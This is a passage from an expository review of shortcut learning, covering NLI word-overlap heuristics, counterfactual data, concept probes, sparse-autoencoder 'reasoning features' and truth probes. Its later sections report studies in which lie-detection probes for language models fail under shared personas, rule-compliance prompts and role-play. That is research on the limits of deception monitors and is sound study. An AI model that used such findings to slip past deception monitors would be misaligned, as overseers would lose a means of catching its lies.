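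reliance = (2/*n*) (|Σ<sub>i</sub> ŷ<sub>i</sub> sign(*z*<sub>s,i</sub>)| − |Σ<sub>i</sub> ŷ<sub>i</sub> sign(*z*<sub>c,i</sub>)|)

A classifier's reliance is 1 if it uses only the shortcut and −1 if it uses only the core feature. The **shortcut bias** is the network's reliance minus the ideal classifier's.

When the two features were equally predictive, networks favored the amplified one. With enough amplification, they favored it even when it was less predictive. With the shortcut amplified 64 times and predictivities of 0.85 and 0.9, deeper networks were more biased toward the shortcut. When the features were equally predictive, networks with nonlinear neurons were more biased than linear ones. Since the data were the same within each comparison, the architecture must have caused these differences.

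A mathematical analysis of very wide networks with one hidden layer gives the same result. In a linear network, amplification gives neither feature an advantage. In a network of ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative inputs, the more influential feature is the one with the larger product α<sub>i</sub>μ<sub>i</sub>. By this rule, a feature with predictivity 0.85 would need only 1.24 times the amplification of a feature with predictivity 0.9 to become more influential. But the rule gives only the direction of the bias, and its derivation uses several approximations, so the effect could be negligible near that threshold.

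Hermann and colleagues found the same trade-off in images. They drew a circle and a square whose colors encoded the two hidden numbers, and a ResNet-18 favored the larger object even when it was less predictive. In the Waterbirds dataset, they kept the bird's predictivity at 0.99 and varied the background's. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on images where the two conflicted fell much faster than an ideal classifier's would. They conclude that the background is more available than the bird.

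That comparison alone doesn't establish the conclusion, because relying partly on the background makes sense when the bird is hard to recognize. Changing the background directly gives better evidence. When Hermann and colleagues removed color from the background or reduced its share of the picture, networks classified the birds in conflicting images more accurately.

A shortcut's availability and its correlation with the label are harder to separate outside a synthetic dataset. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measured availability in trained models and found that it rose with the correlation. In Waterbirds, the large number of landbirds acted as a second shortcut, which complicated the measurement.

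### Word overlap in place of meaning

Language offers a case in which researchers could count how often the training data contradicted a shortcut. In natural language inference, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and judges whether the premise entails the hypothesis. Take this pair:

- **Premise:** The judge was paid by the actor.
- **Hypothesis:** The actor paid the judge.

The hypothesis follows from the first premise but not from "The actor was paid by the judge", although both premises contain every word of the hypothesis. A model that answers "entailment" whenever the words match will be correct only for the first premise.

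*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) tested whether models rely on the rule that a premise entails any sentence made from its words. It also tested two narrower rules, that a premise entails any unbroken string of its words and that it entails any complete phrase or clause within it. The test set, HANS, has 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates. The rules give the right answer for half of the pairs and the wrong answer for the rest, so models can be scored separately on aligned and conflicting inputs.

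Four models trained on MultiNLI, a standard collection of 392,702 sentence pairs, were nearly perfect on the aligned half of HANS. On the conflicting half, most scores were below 10%, where guessing would give 50%. BERT, the strongest of the four, scored 0% when the hypothesis swapped the premise's subject and object. People found HANS harder than MultiNLI but were about equally accurate on both halves of HANS, so difficulty can't explain the models' pattern of errors.

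The training data favored learning the word-overlap rule. McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 MultiNLI pairs that supported it and 261 that contradicted it. A model could label 133 of those 261 correctly with another shortcut, because the premise contained a negation and the hypothesis didn't.

Their results suggest that the model's design also matters. A model that received each sentence's grammatical structure did better on some conflicting pairs than two others trained on the same data. They attribute BERT's errors mainly to the training data. Other tests had shown that BERT can distinguish subjects from objects, so it had apparently not learned from MultiNLI that the distinction matters for inference.

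To test this, McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new pairs like those in HANS to the training data, equal to about 8% of the original set. Most of the models then did very well on HANS. A model that ignores word order still failed where order was essential, because more data can't make up for information that the architecture discards.

The added pairs didn't help in every case, however. When they included passive premises that didn't entail their hypotheses but none that did, BERT misclassified every pair in which a passive premise did entail its hypothesis. It had probably learned another shortcut, that a passive premise means "no entailment".

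### How many exceptions are enough

The added pairs contained about 15,000 exceptions to the rules, nearly 60 times the 261 exceptions to the word-overlap rule in MultiNLI. McCoy and colleagues didn't test how few would have worked. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) measured this in *Learning Which Features Matter* for RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT. They pretrained versions of it on different amounts of text, then fine-tuned them (trained them further on a particular task).

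Each of Warstadt and colleagues' 20 tasks paired a linguistic feature with a surface feature. In one task, every positive training sentence had a main verb ending in "-ing" and contained the word "the", and no negative sentence had either feature. They then replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the 10,000 training sentences with sentences in which only the linguistic feature matched the label. In every test sentence, the two features predicted opposite labels.

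| Words of pretraining | Share of exceptions at which the linguistic rule began to win |
|---|---|
| 1 million | Not reached at 1% |
| 10 million or 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | Mixed results with no exceptions at all |

The thresholds are averages over very different tasks. Most models ignored sentence length even without exceptions, but strongly favored capitalization. When irregular past-tense verbs were paired with capitalized titles, ten exceptions in 10,000 examples were enough for the model with the most pretraining to track the verbs instead.

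In control tasks with no competing cue, most of the models could learn either kind of feature, including many that went on to use the surface rule. The models therefore learned during pretraining to encode the linguistic features long before they learned to favor them. This supports the second view's distinction between encoding and use. It also shows that a learner's bias can come from its pretraining data.

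These thresholds don't carry over to other settings. About 5% of the training images in Waterbirds are exceptions, and the standard network still misclassified 40% of the group it did worst on. The noisy feature in Shah and colleagues' experiment also failed for 5% of examples, and their networks kept using it. This is probably partly because a network can memorize exceptions, which lowers its training error without changing its rule. The variety of the examples probably matters too. Sentences from a few templates are so similar that ten may represent all the rest, whereas 56 photographs of waterbirds on land show only a few of the ways such a scene can look. Developers of lie detectors and of agents with ambiguous goals also need to know how many exceptions are enough.

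A network's activations can still encode a cue after training on examples that break its correlation with the label. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) trained small networks on synthetic data, varying how strongly a cue correlated with the label. Cues that the right answer partly depends on, like word overlap, remained easy to extract from the activations even at zero correlation. Irrelevant cues, like stray punctuation, became harder to extract as the correlation weakened.

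### Fine-tuning, rewards and prompts

Later work on language models extended the idea of availability to what a model has already learned. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) builds on an earlier finding that a feature's influence on a fine-tuned model can be predicted from how easily a probe can extract it after pretraining and how much evidence the fine-tuning data gives for it. The paper reports the same bias toward extractable features when models are fine-tuned with rewards instead of labels.

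In-context learning, where a model infers a task from examples in its prompt, is a different case. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) gave models examples that fitted more than one feature. GPT-3 clearly preferred some features over others, such as sentiment over topic, and short explanations in the prompt could steer these preferences. The paper also notes that extractability doesn't carry over straightforwardly to this setting.

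Training on many tasks does not reliably remove shortcuts either. *Think Twice* (2023) compared question-answering models and found that Flan-T5, which was trained on a large mixture of tasks, relied on misleading features barely more than people do. T0, which was also trained on many tasks, relied on them more than models fine-tuned on a single biased dataset did. More pretraining and larger model size generally reduced this reliance, with exceptions.

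All these models are old by the standards of late 2026, so their particular preferences are weak evidence about those of current models. The newer result for Qwen3-VL doesn't show which property the model would have chosen if the examples in its prompts had fitted both, because those examples pointed toward the intended evidence.

### Revised reviews and contrast sets

If few examples in a dataset break a correlation, people can write more. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to reverse the sentiment of film reviews without making unnecessary changes. One worker changed "one of the worst ever scenes" to "one of the wildest" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. Across each pair of original and revised reviews, everything the worker left unchanged, including the genre, appears once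 with each label, so it can't predict sentiment.

The table compares a linear classifier, which adds up evidence from individual words, with BERT.

| Training reviews | Linear, original reviews | Linear, revised reviews | BERT, original reviews | BERT, revised reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 1,700 revised | 58.3% | 91.2% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| 1,700 of each | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
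| 3,400 original | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |

The last row controls for the amount of data. Compared with that row, training on the mixed set lowered each classifier's score on original reviews by less than two points and raised the linear classifier's score on revised reviews by 33 points. Words such as "horror" and "romantic" were among those the linear classifier relied on most when it trained only on original reviews, but not when it trained on both versions. BERT improved less because it already handled revised reviews fairly well without training on them, perhaps because of its pretraining.

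In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) used edited examples for testing instead of training. Experts slightly altered examples from ten test sets, usually so that the right answer changed. An original and its altered versions form a contrast set, and a model's consistency is the share of sets in which it gets every example right. BERT's accuracy on film reviews fell from 93.8% on the originals to 84.2% on the altered versions, while people scored about 94% on both.

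Consistency can show that a model favors one answer regardless of the input, even when accuracy doesn't. A grammatical parser had to decide what "with" belongs to in "They demanded talks with local US commanders" and in "They demanded talks with great urgency". It was right on 64.7% of original sentences and 46.0% of altered ones. If its errors had been independent, it would have been right about both in roughly 30% of pairs, but its consistency was only 17.3%. For BERT on the film reviews, the same calculation gives 79%, close to its actual consistency of 77.8%. The parser therefore tended to give the same answer whatever followed "with". Gardner and colleagues also draw this conclusion, and stress that contrast sets can show that a model has learned a wrong rule but not that it has learned the right one.

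### The editors' own habits

People who edit data can introduce new regularities while removing old ones. Kaushik and colleagues' results suggest that this happened in their revised reviews. The linear classifier trained only on revised reviews did badly on original ones, and BERT could tell the two apart 77.3% of the time. The revised reviews therefore differ from the originals in more than sentiment, although these other differences can't predict sentiment by themselves when the original and revised sets each contain equal numbers of positive and negative reviews.

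The workers' habits did more harm in inference. Kaushik and colleagues also collected revised sentence pairs, and "no" was among the words that workers most often inserted to turn an entailed hypothesis into a contradiction. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) trained one RoBERTa model on 8,300 original and revised pairs and another on 8,300 ordinary pairs. The models did about equally well on MultiNLI. But when the researchers added "and false is not true" to each hypothesis, which doesn't change its meaning, the model trained with revised pairs did worse than the other, and worse even than a model trained on only the 1,700 original pairs. Huang and colleagues suspect that the edits strengthened an existing link between negation and contradiction.

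Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, identified a subtler problem. Suppose that two features, *r*<sub>1</sub> and *r*<sub>2</sub>, are both valid evidence for the label, but editors change only *r*<sub>1</sub>. If *r*<sub>2</sub> has mean *y*μ<sub>2</sub> in the originals, each edited copy keeps the same value of *r*<sub>2</sub> with the opposite label. Over the combined data, the average product of label and feature is

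½ μ<sub>2</sub> − ½ μ<sub>2</sub> = 0

A valid feature that workers leave unedited looks exactly as uninformative as a spurious one. For example, if workers always change "eating" to "drinking", a model can learn to ignore the difference between "two children" and "three children". In a simplified linear model with all features suitably scaled, incomplete editing is worse than no editing if the edited features carry less than about 77% of the valid signal.

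Their experiments with RoBERTa showed the same effect. After training on pairs that differed by an inserted phrase, the model was 79.3% accurate on new pairs of that type, compared with 74.9% after training on the same amount of ordinary data. On pairs that differed by a negation, its accuracy was 55.0% after training on the inserted-phrase pairs and 69.3% after training on ordinary data.

The objection therefore holds for narrow edits but not for edited data in general. Joshi and He found that, with the size of the training set fixed, more types of edit led to higher accuracy on MultiNLI. In Kaushik and colleagues' experiments, BERT scored 85.1% on Amazon product reviews when trained on both the original and edited film reviews, compared with 80.0% when trained on the same number of original reviews, so it had learned more than the editors' habits. Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022), in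 *NeuroCounterfactuals*, dropped the requirement that edits be minimal. They used a language model to write looser versions with the opposite sentiment, and in some settings these were better training data than human-edited versions. Looser edits vary more of the valid evidence, but they also change more than one property at a time, which makes them less useful for finding out which property a network follows.

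## Whether internal features and probes follow the cue or the property

A probe is a trained classifier, so it can learn a shortcut, such as detecting grass instead of cows, regardless of how the network itself represents cows. Researchers therefore have to run conflict and decorrelation tests on the probe or feature, as they do on a network's output, to find out whether an internal state tracks the cue or the property.

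### Concept vectors trained without the concept

In image models, a concept activation vector is the direction a linear probe finds when it separates photographs that contain, say, a horse from photographs that don't. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, measured how accurate such a probe can be without learning the concept. They used the activations of a ResNet-50 and 148 kinds of object, and followed the same steps for each:

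1. They trained an ordinary probe on 50 photographs with the object and 50 without it.
2. They ran this probe on more photographs without the object until it had wrongly classified 50 of them as positive.
3. They trained a second probe to separate these false positives from the original 50 photographs without the object. The second probe never saw the object.
4. They tested both probes on new photographs, half of which contained the object.

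The ordinary probes were 81% accurate on average, and the probes trained without the object were 74% accurate. The directions of the two kinds of probe were also similar, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The directions for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear in the same rooms, had a similarity of only 0.44.

The second probe's 74% accuracy on new photographs is better evidence than its similarity to the first probe that ordinary probes rely on an object's usual surroundings. The two probes would be somewhat similar anyway, because they trained on the same negatives and the false positives already scored high along the first probe's direction. But the second probe could reach that accuracy only by using cues that accompany the object. For buildings, many probes gave weight to the upper corners of the image, possibly to detect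 sky.

### Looking for a reasoning feature

A probe starts from a concept that a researcher has chosen, whereas a sparse autoencoder starts from the activations alone. It is a small network that turns an activation vector *h* into a much longer list of numbers *z*, then rebuilds *h* as a weighted sum of learned directions:

*h* ≈ *z*<sub>1</sub>*d*<sub>1</sub> + *z*<sub>2</sub>*d*<sub>2</sub> + …

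Training typically minimizes the rebuilding error plus a penalty, λ Σ<sub>i</sub> |*z*<sub>i</sub>|, which keeps most of the numbers at zero for any one input. Researchers call each position in the list a feature and name it after looking at the texts on which it is active, so the name is only a hypothesis about what the feature follows.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested one such hypothesis. Earlier studies had compared features' activity on step-by-step solutions and on other text, and had named those with large differences "reasoning features". But step-by-step solutions also contain more words like "wait" and "let". Ma and colleagues count a feature as a genuine reasoning feature only if it meets three criteria:

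- It is reliably active on text that involves reasoning, and much less active on other text.
- It stays inactive on other text that merely contains phrases typical of reasoning, such as "therefore".
- Its activity hardly changes when a paraphrase alters the wording of a piece of reasoning but not its logic.

They used the first criterion to choose candidate features. For each feature they computed Cohen's *d*, the difference between its mean activity on reasoning text and on other text, divided by the pooled standard deviation. A feature that averages 3 on reasoning text and 2 on other text, with a pooled standard deviation of 1.25, has a *d* of 0.8. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. They kept the 100 features with the highest *d* in each of 22 configurations, each a combination of a model, a layer and a collection of reasoning text.

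### Inserting words and paraphrasing

To test the second criterion, Ma and colleagues used token injection. They found the words and short phrases on which each candidate was most active and inserted a few of them into ordinary web text. They then computed *d* again, between the altered and original text. Depending on the configuration, between 45% and 90% of the candidates showed at least a small, statistically significant effect (*d* of 0.2 or more).

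That threshold is generous, especially since the researchers inserted the words in several ways and counted the strongest effect. In the 14 configurations they report most fully, between 23% and 66% of candidates showed a large effect. On average, though, inserting a few words could raise a candidate's activity about as much as real reasoning did. The mean *d* ranged from 0.52 to 1.47 across configurations, compared with 0.68 to 1.04 for the original difference between reasoning and other text.

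The third criterion applied to the candidates that the insertions had left almost unchanged. Ma and colleagues examined 248 of these using another language model, Gemini 3 Pro. It proposed what each feature was detecting, then wrote non-reasoning text that should activate the feature and paraphrases of reasoning that should not. Non-reasoning text counted as a counterexample if it raised the feature's activity above half its maximum on the original reasoning samples, and a paraphrase counted if the activity stayed below 5% of that maximum. The search ran for up to ten rounds and could stop once it had three counterexamples of each kind.

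None of the 248 features passed. Many were active on openings such as "Let's break down" or "The problem asks", whether or not any reasoning followed.

Token injection and Gemini's text without reasoning present a cue without the property, like the horse on grass, while a paraphrase presents the property without the cue, like the cow on sand. Inserted words had hardly affected the 248 features, but Gemini produced text without reasoning that activated them and paraphrases of reasoning that did not, so they probably follow cues more complex than a few words. The larger group of features that responded to inserted words was not tested on paraphrases, so some of those features may also respond to reasoning that lacks the usual words.

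The search was also adversarial, so it shows that exceptions exist but not how often they occur in ordinary text. Running the same search on a feature whose meaning nobody disputes would show whether any feature can pass.

### Why sparsity favors a stable cue

Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect such results. Suppose that the activation vector for a piece of reasoning has two parts:

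*h* = *a* *v*<sub>1</sub> + *b* *g*

The direction *v*<sub>1</sub> represents a cue common to all reasoning text, such as the word "wait". The vector *g* is random variation spread evenly over *k* − 1 other directions, and represents the many ways of writing the same reasoning. Even if the autoencoder has learned all these directions perfectly, the penalty shrinks each coordinate by λ/2 and sets any coordinate smaller than λ/2 to zero.

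Take λ = 0.4, so that the cutoff is 0.2. A cue of size 1 survives as 0.8. If the variation also has a total size of about 1 but covers 100 directions, each coordinate is typically about 0.1, and some 95% of them disappear. The theorem puts a limit on how much of the variation's squared size can survive on average:

*b*² · 2φ(*u*)/*u*, where *u* = λ√(*k* − 1) / (2*b*)

Here φ is the standard normal density. In the example, *u* is 2, so at most about 5% survives. With 400 directions, *u* is 4 and the limit falls below 0.01%.

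The result depends on the assumption that the cue is the only thing all reasoning texts share. If a network had a direction for reasoning itself that was active whatever the wording, the penalty would preserve it as easily as it preserves "wait". The theorem therefore explains why an autoencoder would pick out the cue if the network spreads reasoning over many directions, but it doesn't show that networks do this. Ma and colleagues present it only as motivation for their experiments.

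### Whether the criteria are too strict

Ma and colleagues call their definition "intentionally strict". A language model receives reasoning only as words, so any feature that tracks reasoning must respond to words in some way. The word "therefore", for example, is fair evidence of an argument. A feature that combined dozens of such signs would become somewhat more active when an experimenter inserted three of them, much as a cow detector might respond weakly to a picture of horns.

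This objection has some force against the figure of 45% to 90%, which includes small effects, but less against the paraphrase results, because a feature that combined many signs should survive the loss of a few. A stronger objection is that the criteria require a single feature to cover all reasoning. A model might have one feature for comparing cases and another for noticing a mistake, and neither would be active throughout. Ma and colleagues accept that their results don't rule out reasoning spread across many features.

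A cue detector can also be one step in computing the property. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, studied the simplest cue detectors, features active on one word and its variants. Removing such features significantly lowered the model's score for the word in 178 of 208 combinations of model, autoencoder and layer. Removals in early layers disrupted the layers that followed, while those in late layers changed the output directly.

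Models therefore use word detectors, and a later layer could combine many of them into an estimate of whether the text contains an argument. Cho and colleagues measured effects on the word itself, not on reasoning, so they did not test this possibility. The results also varied with the autoencoder. For one family, the word almost always returned to near its original rank among the model's predictions, apparently because other features carried the same information.

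### Probes for truth

Truth is an especially difficult distal property for a probe, because a true sentence and a false one can have the same form. Labels are a problem too, since researchers may not know everything a model knows. One well-known method, contrast-consistent search, therefore does without them. It takes a question *q* with each of its two possible answers, *x*<sup>+</sup> and *x*<sup>−</sup>, and trains a probe *p* to minimize

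[*p*(*x*<sup>+</sup>) − (1 − *p*(*x*<sup>−</sup>))]² + min{*p*(*x*<sup>+</sup>), *p*(*x*<sup>−</sup>)}²

The first term makes the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. The method's inventors expected few properties other than truth to satisfy both.

However, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe for any yes-or-no property of the question can also bring the loss to zero. For example, suppose *h*(*q*) is 1 if the question has an even number of letters and 0 otherwise, and the probe outputs *p*(*x*<sup>+</sup>) = *h*(*q*) and *p*(*x*<sup>−</sup>) = 1 − *h*(*q*). The first term is zero because the two values add up to 1, and the second is zero because one of them is 0. This is the lowest possible loss, so a probe for truth can't do better.

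The proof doesn't establish which property a probe will find in practice, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments. They gave the language model Chinchilla prompts containing film reviews, and added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The probes' accuracy on whether a review was positive fell to 50%, and many probes separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. When the prompt instead included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted Alice's opinion. In another task, the prompt described only Alice's general position, and almost half of the probes learned her opinion on the items that position affected. The probes differed only in their random starting weights.

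The model still encoded the sentiment of the reviews. The sentiment was visible in plots of the activations, but less prominent than the added words. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that these methods find whatever is most prominent.

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) used labelled statements to try to separate truth from likelihood. A model usually assigns high probability to true statements of the form "The city of X is in Y", and the correlation between truth and likelihood was 0.85 for LLaMA-2-70B. For negated statements the correlation was −0.63, because the most likely country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the statement false. A probe trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance at identifying true statements on some datasets where truth and likelihood conflict. Probes trained on true and false statements transferred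 much better across topics, so the larger models apparently encoded more than likelihood.

Smaller models did not always encode truth in a general form. In LLaMA-2-13B, the direction from false to true "larger than" statements was opposite to the direction from false to true "smaller than" statements. This would happen if the model represented whether the first number was larger. The two directions agreed in LLaMA-2-70B. Even in that model, Marks and Tegmark could not distinguish truth from properties such as being commonly believed, because all their statements were uncontroversial.

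Encoding truth could help a language model predict text if true statements appear with other true ones and false statements with false ones. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a one-layer model on data with this pattern. The model first memorized individual facts and later learned to separate true from false statements along a line in activation space. But if true statements appear together because accurate sources produce them, a feature for "accurate source" would help with prediction in the same way.

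### Lie detectors under a shared persona

Developers hope to use such probes to detect lies, which is harder when a model is playing a role. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) defines a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant with no incentive to lie. A false claim therefore counts as a lie even if it suits the character the model is playing.

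Researchers wrote prompts for 15 characters who reject basic facts, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a wizard from the Harry Potter books. Three models each answered 1,486 questions twice, once in character and once as an ordinary assistant. For example, one character, a conspiracy theorist, said that the government had filmed the Moon landing on a set, while the assistant said that the landing was real.

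A probe could separate these answers perfectly using only the prompt, because every false answer came after a character prompt and every true one after the assistant prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues removed this link in a shared-persona test by placing true and false answers after the same character prompt, so a probe can separate them only by using the answers themselves.

They also built three sets of conflict inputs, each of which opposes truth to a different cue:

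- **Likelihood.** The prompt shows a quiz that awards points for wrong answers, with many rounds of mostly wrong answers. The false answer to the next question is then always likelier than the true one.
- **Persona belief.** The prompt says that a character called Nora believes 7 × 6 is 13, but that the reply may agree or disagree with Nora.
- **Compliance.** The prompt requires an answer in square brackets. For 7 + 6, the true answer is "(13)", which breaks the rule, and the false one is "[11]", which follows it.

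The table shows AUROCs for five probes on Llama 3.3 70B, and for one of them also on Gemma 4 31B. The facts probe was trained on true and false statements about cities and Spanish words. The instruction probe was trained on identical facts preceded by an instruction to be honest or dishonest. The follow-up probe reads the activations while the model answers the question "Did you lie?" The paired-answer probe was trained on true and false answers to the same prompts. The retrained probe is von Klinski and colleagues' own.

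| Probe | Original prompts | Shared persona | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Instruction | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Follow-up | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Paired-answer | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Retrained | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Follow-up, on Gemma 4 | 1.000 | 0.171 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.990 |

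On Llama, eight of the nine earlier probes in the full comparison scored below chance on the compliance test. Seven of those scored below 0.2, so they usually ranked the false answer that follows the rule above the true one that breaks it.

Most of the earlier probes also did worse under a shared persona. On Llama, the follow-up probe scored 0.991 when the researchers inserted both answers after the ordinary assistant prompt, compared with 0.328 after the character prompts, so inserting answers that the model would not have given does not alone explain the lower scores.

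To make the retrained probe, von Klinski and colleagues added forced-opposite questions to the kind of data used for the facts probe. In one example, the prompt tells the model always to answer "No" and then asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training data includes both answers and labels "Yes" as honest, although "No" follows the instruction and is far more likely. In the added questions, truth therefore conflicts with both compliance and likelihood.

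On Llama, adding the forced-opposite questions raised the compliance score from 0.105 to 1.000, but raised the shared-persona score only from 0.885 to 0.976. An earlier change had raised the shared-persona score more, from 0.607 to 0.898, by reading the activations at the marker that ends the answer instead of at the last word of the statement. On Gemma 4, the facts probe scored only 0.215 under a shared persona and the retrained probe scored 0.988, so the forced-opposite questions probably caused most of the improvement there.

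### When a falsehood is not a lie

A probe can also report deception where there is none. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested two probes that Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had trained on Llama 3.3 70B, one using honest and dishonest instructions and the other using role-play in which a character has a reason to lie. Gupta and colleagues wrote prompts that lead the model to make false statements without trying to mislead the user, such as requests for sarcasm, a game of "wrong answers only", or an actor's rehearsal of a line.

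On these three kinds of prompt, the probes falsely reported deception in 87% to 100% of cases, compared with fewer than 36% when the model translated or paraphrased a character's lie. When the model spoke as a medieval peasant, the role-play probe raised a false alarm 96% of the time and the instruction probe 4% of the time. Both probes therefore respond to something other than an intention to deceive, and that something differs between them.

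When a model plays a medieval peasant and states the peasant's false beliefs, Gupta and colleagues count the statements as honest, whereas von Klinski and colleagues count such statements as lies when the model plays a medieval physician. A probe that satisfied one definition would fail the other group's test. Neither definition is wrong, but a "deception detector" could be detecting either that the model is contradicting what it otherwise says or that it is trying to mislead someone, and a model playing a role can do the first without the second.

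Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained 2,000 deception probes on Gemma 2 9B. The wording of the honest and dishonest instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in the probes' performance, while the layer, the facts in the training data and the choice of which words the probe read explained less than 6% together. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes capture an intention to deceive. But each pair of training examples contains the same statement after two different instructions, so the probes could equally have learned a trace of the instruction.

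The standard instruction probe scored an AUROC of 0.374 on a set of questions where the model is under pressure to deny facts it knows. The best of 23 probes built from more specific instruction pairs used a pair about dishonesty under pressure and scored 0.697. Natarajan and colleagues chose that pair by its score on the same data, so the figure is probably too high. Probes trained on examples from each of ten deception datasets scored at least 0.993 on nine of them. The activations contain enough information to separate honest from deceptive answers within most of the datasets, but the probes could have used a shortcut, as on any i.i.d. test.

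### What passing the tests establishes

The follow-up probe on Gemma 4 passed all three conflict tests almost perfectly but scored only 0.171 under a shared persona. Von Klinski and colleagues infer that other, unidentified cues must also affect the probe. Conversely, the paired-answer probe on Llama scored 0.032 on compliance but 0.901 under a shared persona, even though true answers break the prompt's instructions in both cases.

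One explanation is that each test covers a narrower cue than its name suggests. Following a rule about brackets may produce quite different activations from staying in character, so a probe can detect one and not the other. A test can also introduce a new cue. In the likelihood set, the prompt states the correct assessment of each question before the model answers, so a probe could pass by detecting whether the answer matches the prompt, without tracking what the model represents as true.

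Among the lie detectors, the retrained probe is the best example of one that follows the property rather than a cue. It had not seen any of the 15 characters in training, and on Llama it scored 0.976 when both answers followed a character prompt and 0.978 when both followed the assistant prompt. A character prompt generally makes the false answer the more likely one and the one that fits the instructions, while the assistant prompt does the same for the true answer. A probe that followed likelihood, compliance with the instructions, or violation of them would therefore have reversed its ranking between the two prompts, but the retrained probe ranked the true answers higher after both.

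On Gemma 3, the probe averaged 0.900 under a shared persona but only 0.693 for the Harry Potter wizard. For all three models, a fictional character had the lowest score. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that facts about well-documented fictional worlds may be entangled with facts about the real one inside the model. They tested only single questions, not long conversations in which a model gradually drifts into a role. The result rules out likelihood and compliance as explanations of how this probe ranked these answers, but another cue that accompanies truth could still explain the ranking.

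### Directions that the network uses

Even a probe that follows truth perfectly may read a direction that the model ignores. Marks and Tegmark tested this by pushing activations along a probe's direction while the model judged whether statements about Spanish words were true. They scaled each push so that, by the probe's measure, it turned an average false statement into an average true one. If *D* is the model's probability for "TRUE" minus its probability for "FALSE", the effect on false statements is

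(*D*<sub>false, pushed</sub> − *D*<sub>false</sub>) / (*D*<sub>true</sub> − *D*<sub>false</sub>)

An effect of 0 means that the push changed nothing, and an effect of 1 means that the model treated false statements as true with the same confidence as it did true ones. The table shows the effect in LLaMA-2-13B for two kinds of probe. Logistic regression finds the boundary that best separates the training examples, while the second method subtracts one class's mean activation from the other's.

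| Training data for the probe | Logistic regression | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|
| Statements about cities | 0.13 | 0.77 |
| The same, with negations | 0.33 | 0.85 |
| "Larger than" statements | 0.28 | 0.71 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.05 | 0.70 |

The two kinds of probe classified the Spanish statements about equally accurately, but their directions had very different effects. Marks and Tegmark attribute this to logistic regression tilting its direction to cancel interference from other features, which can improve the separation but moves the direction away from the one that carries truth. The gap was smaller in the 70-billion-parameter model. In the fourth row, adding "smaller than" statements made the probes more accurate but weakened the effect.

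The last row shows that interventions alone can mislead. A direction for likelihood changed the model's judgments of truth almost as much as the truth directions did, probably because truth and likelihood have a correlation of 0.95 among the Spanish statements. The second row is better evidence for a truth direction. Negation had weakened the link between truth and likelihood in that probe's training data, and the direction still shifted the model's judgments on a different topic by 85% of the possible distance.

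A failed intervention is less informative than a successful one. Gupta and colleagues point out that the best direction for predicting a behavior may differ from the best one for controlling it, so a probe can be a useful detector even if steering along its direction doesn't change the behavior.

The concept vectors partly passed a test of this kind. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues calculated how a small move along the "dog" direction would change the ResNet-50's probability for each of its 1,000 classes. For dog breeds, the probability rose in about 70% of photographs, compared with about half for most other classes. The direction therefore includes something the network uses to recognize dogs, even though such probes also pick up the surroundings. But directions from several late layers had no clear effect on the dog classes. The researchers attribute this to directions that capture the concept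 poorly, because probes generally separate the classes better in later layers.

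## Whether the same reasoning applies to the goals of trained agents

While a classifier that follows the wrong cue gives a wrong label, an agent that does so can carry out a long series of well-chosen actions that lead to the wrong outcome. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment and receives numerical rewards, and training adjusts its network to earn more reward. The trained network, called a policy, chooses an action based on each observation. If two outcomes always earned reward together during training, the policy may pursue either one.

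### A coin at the end of the level

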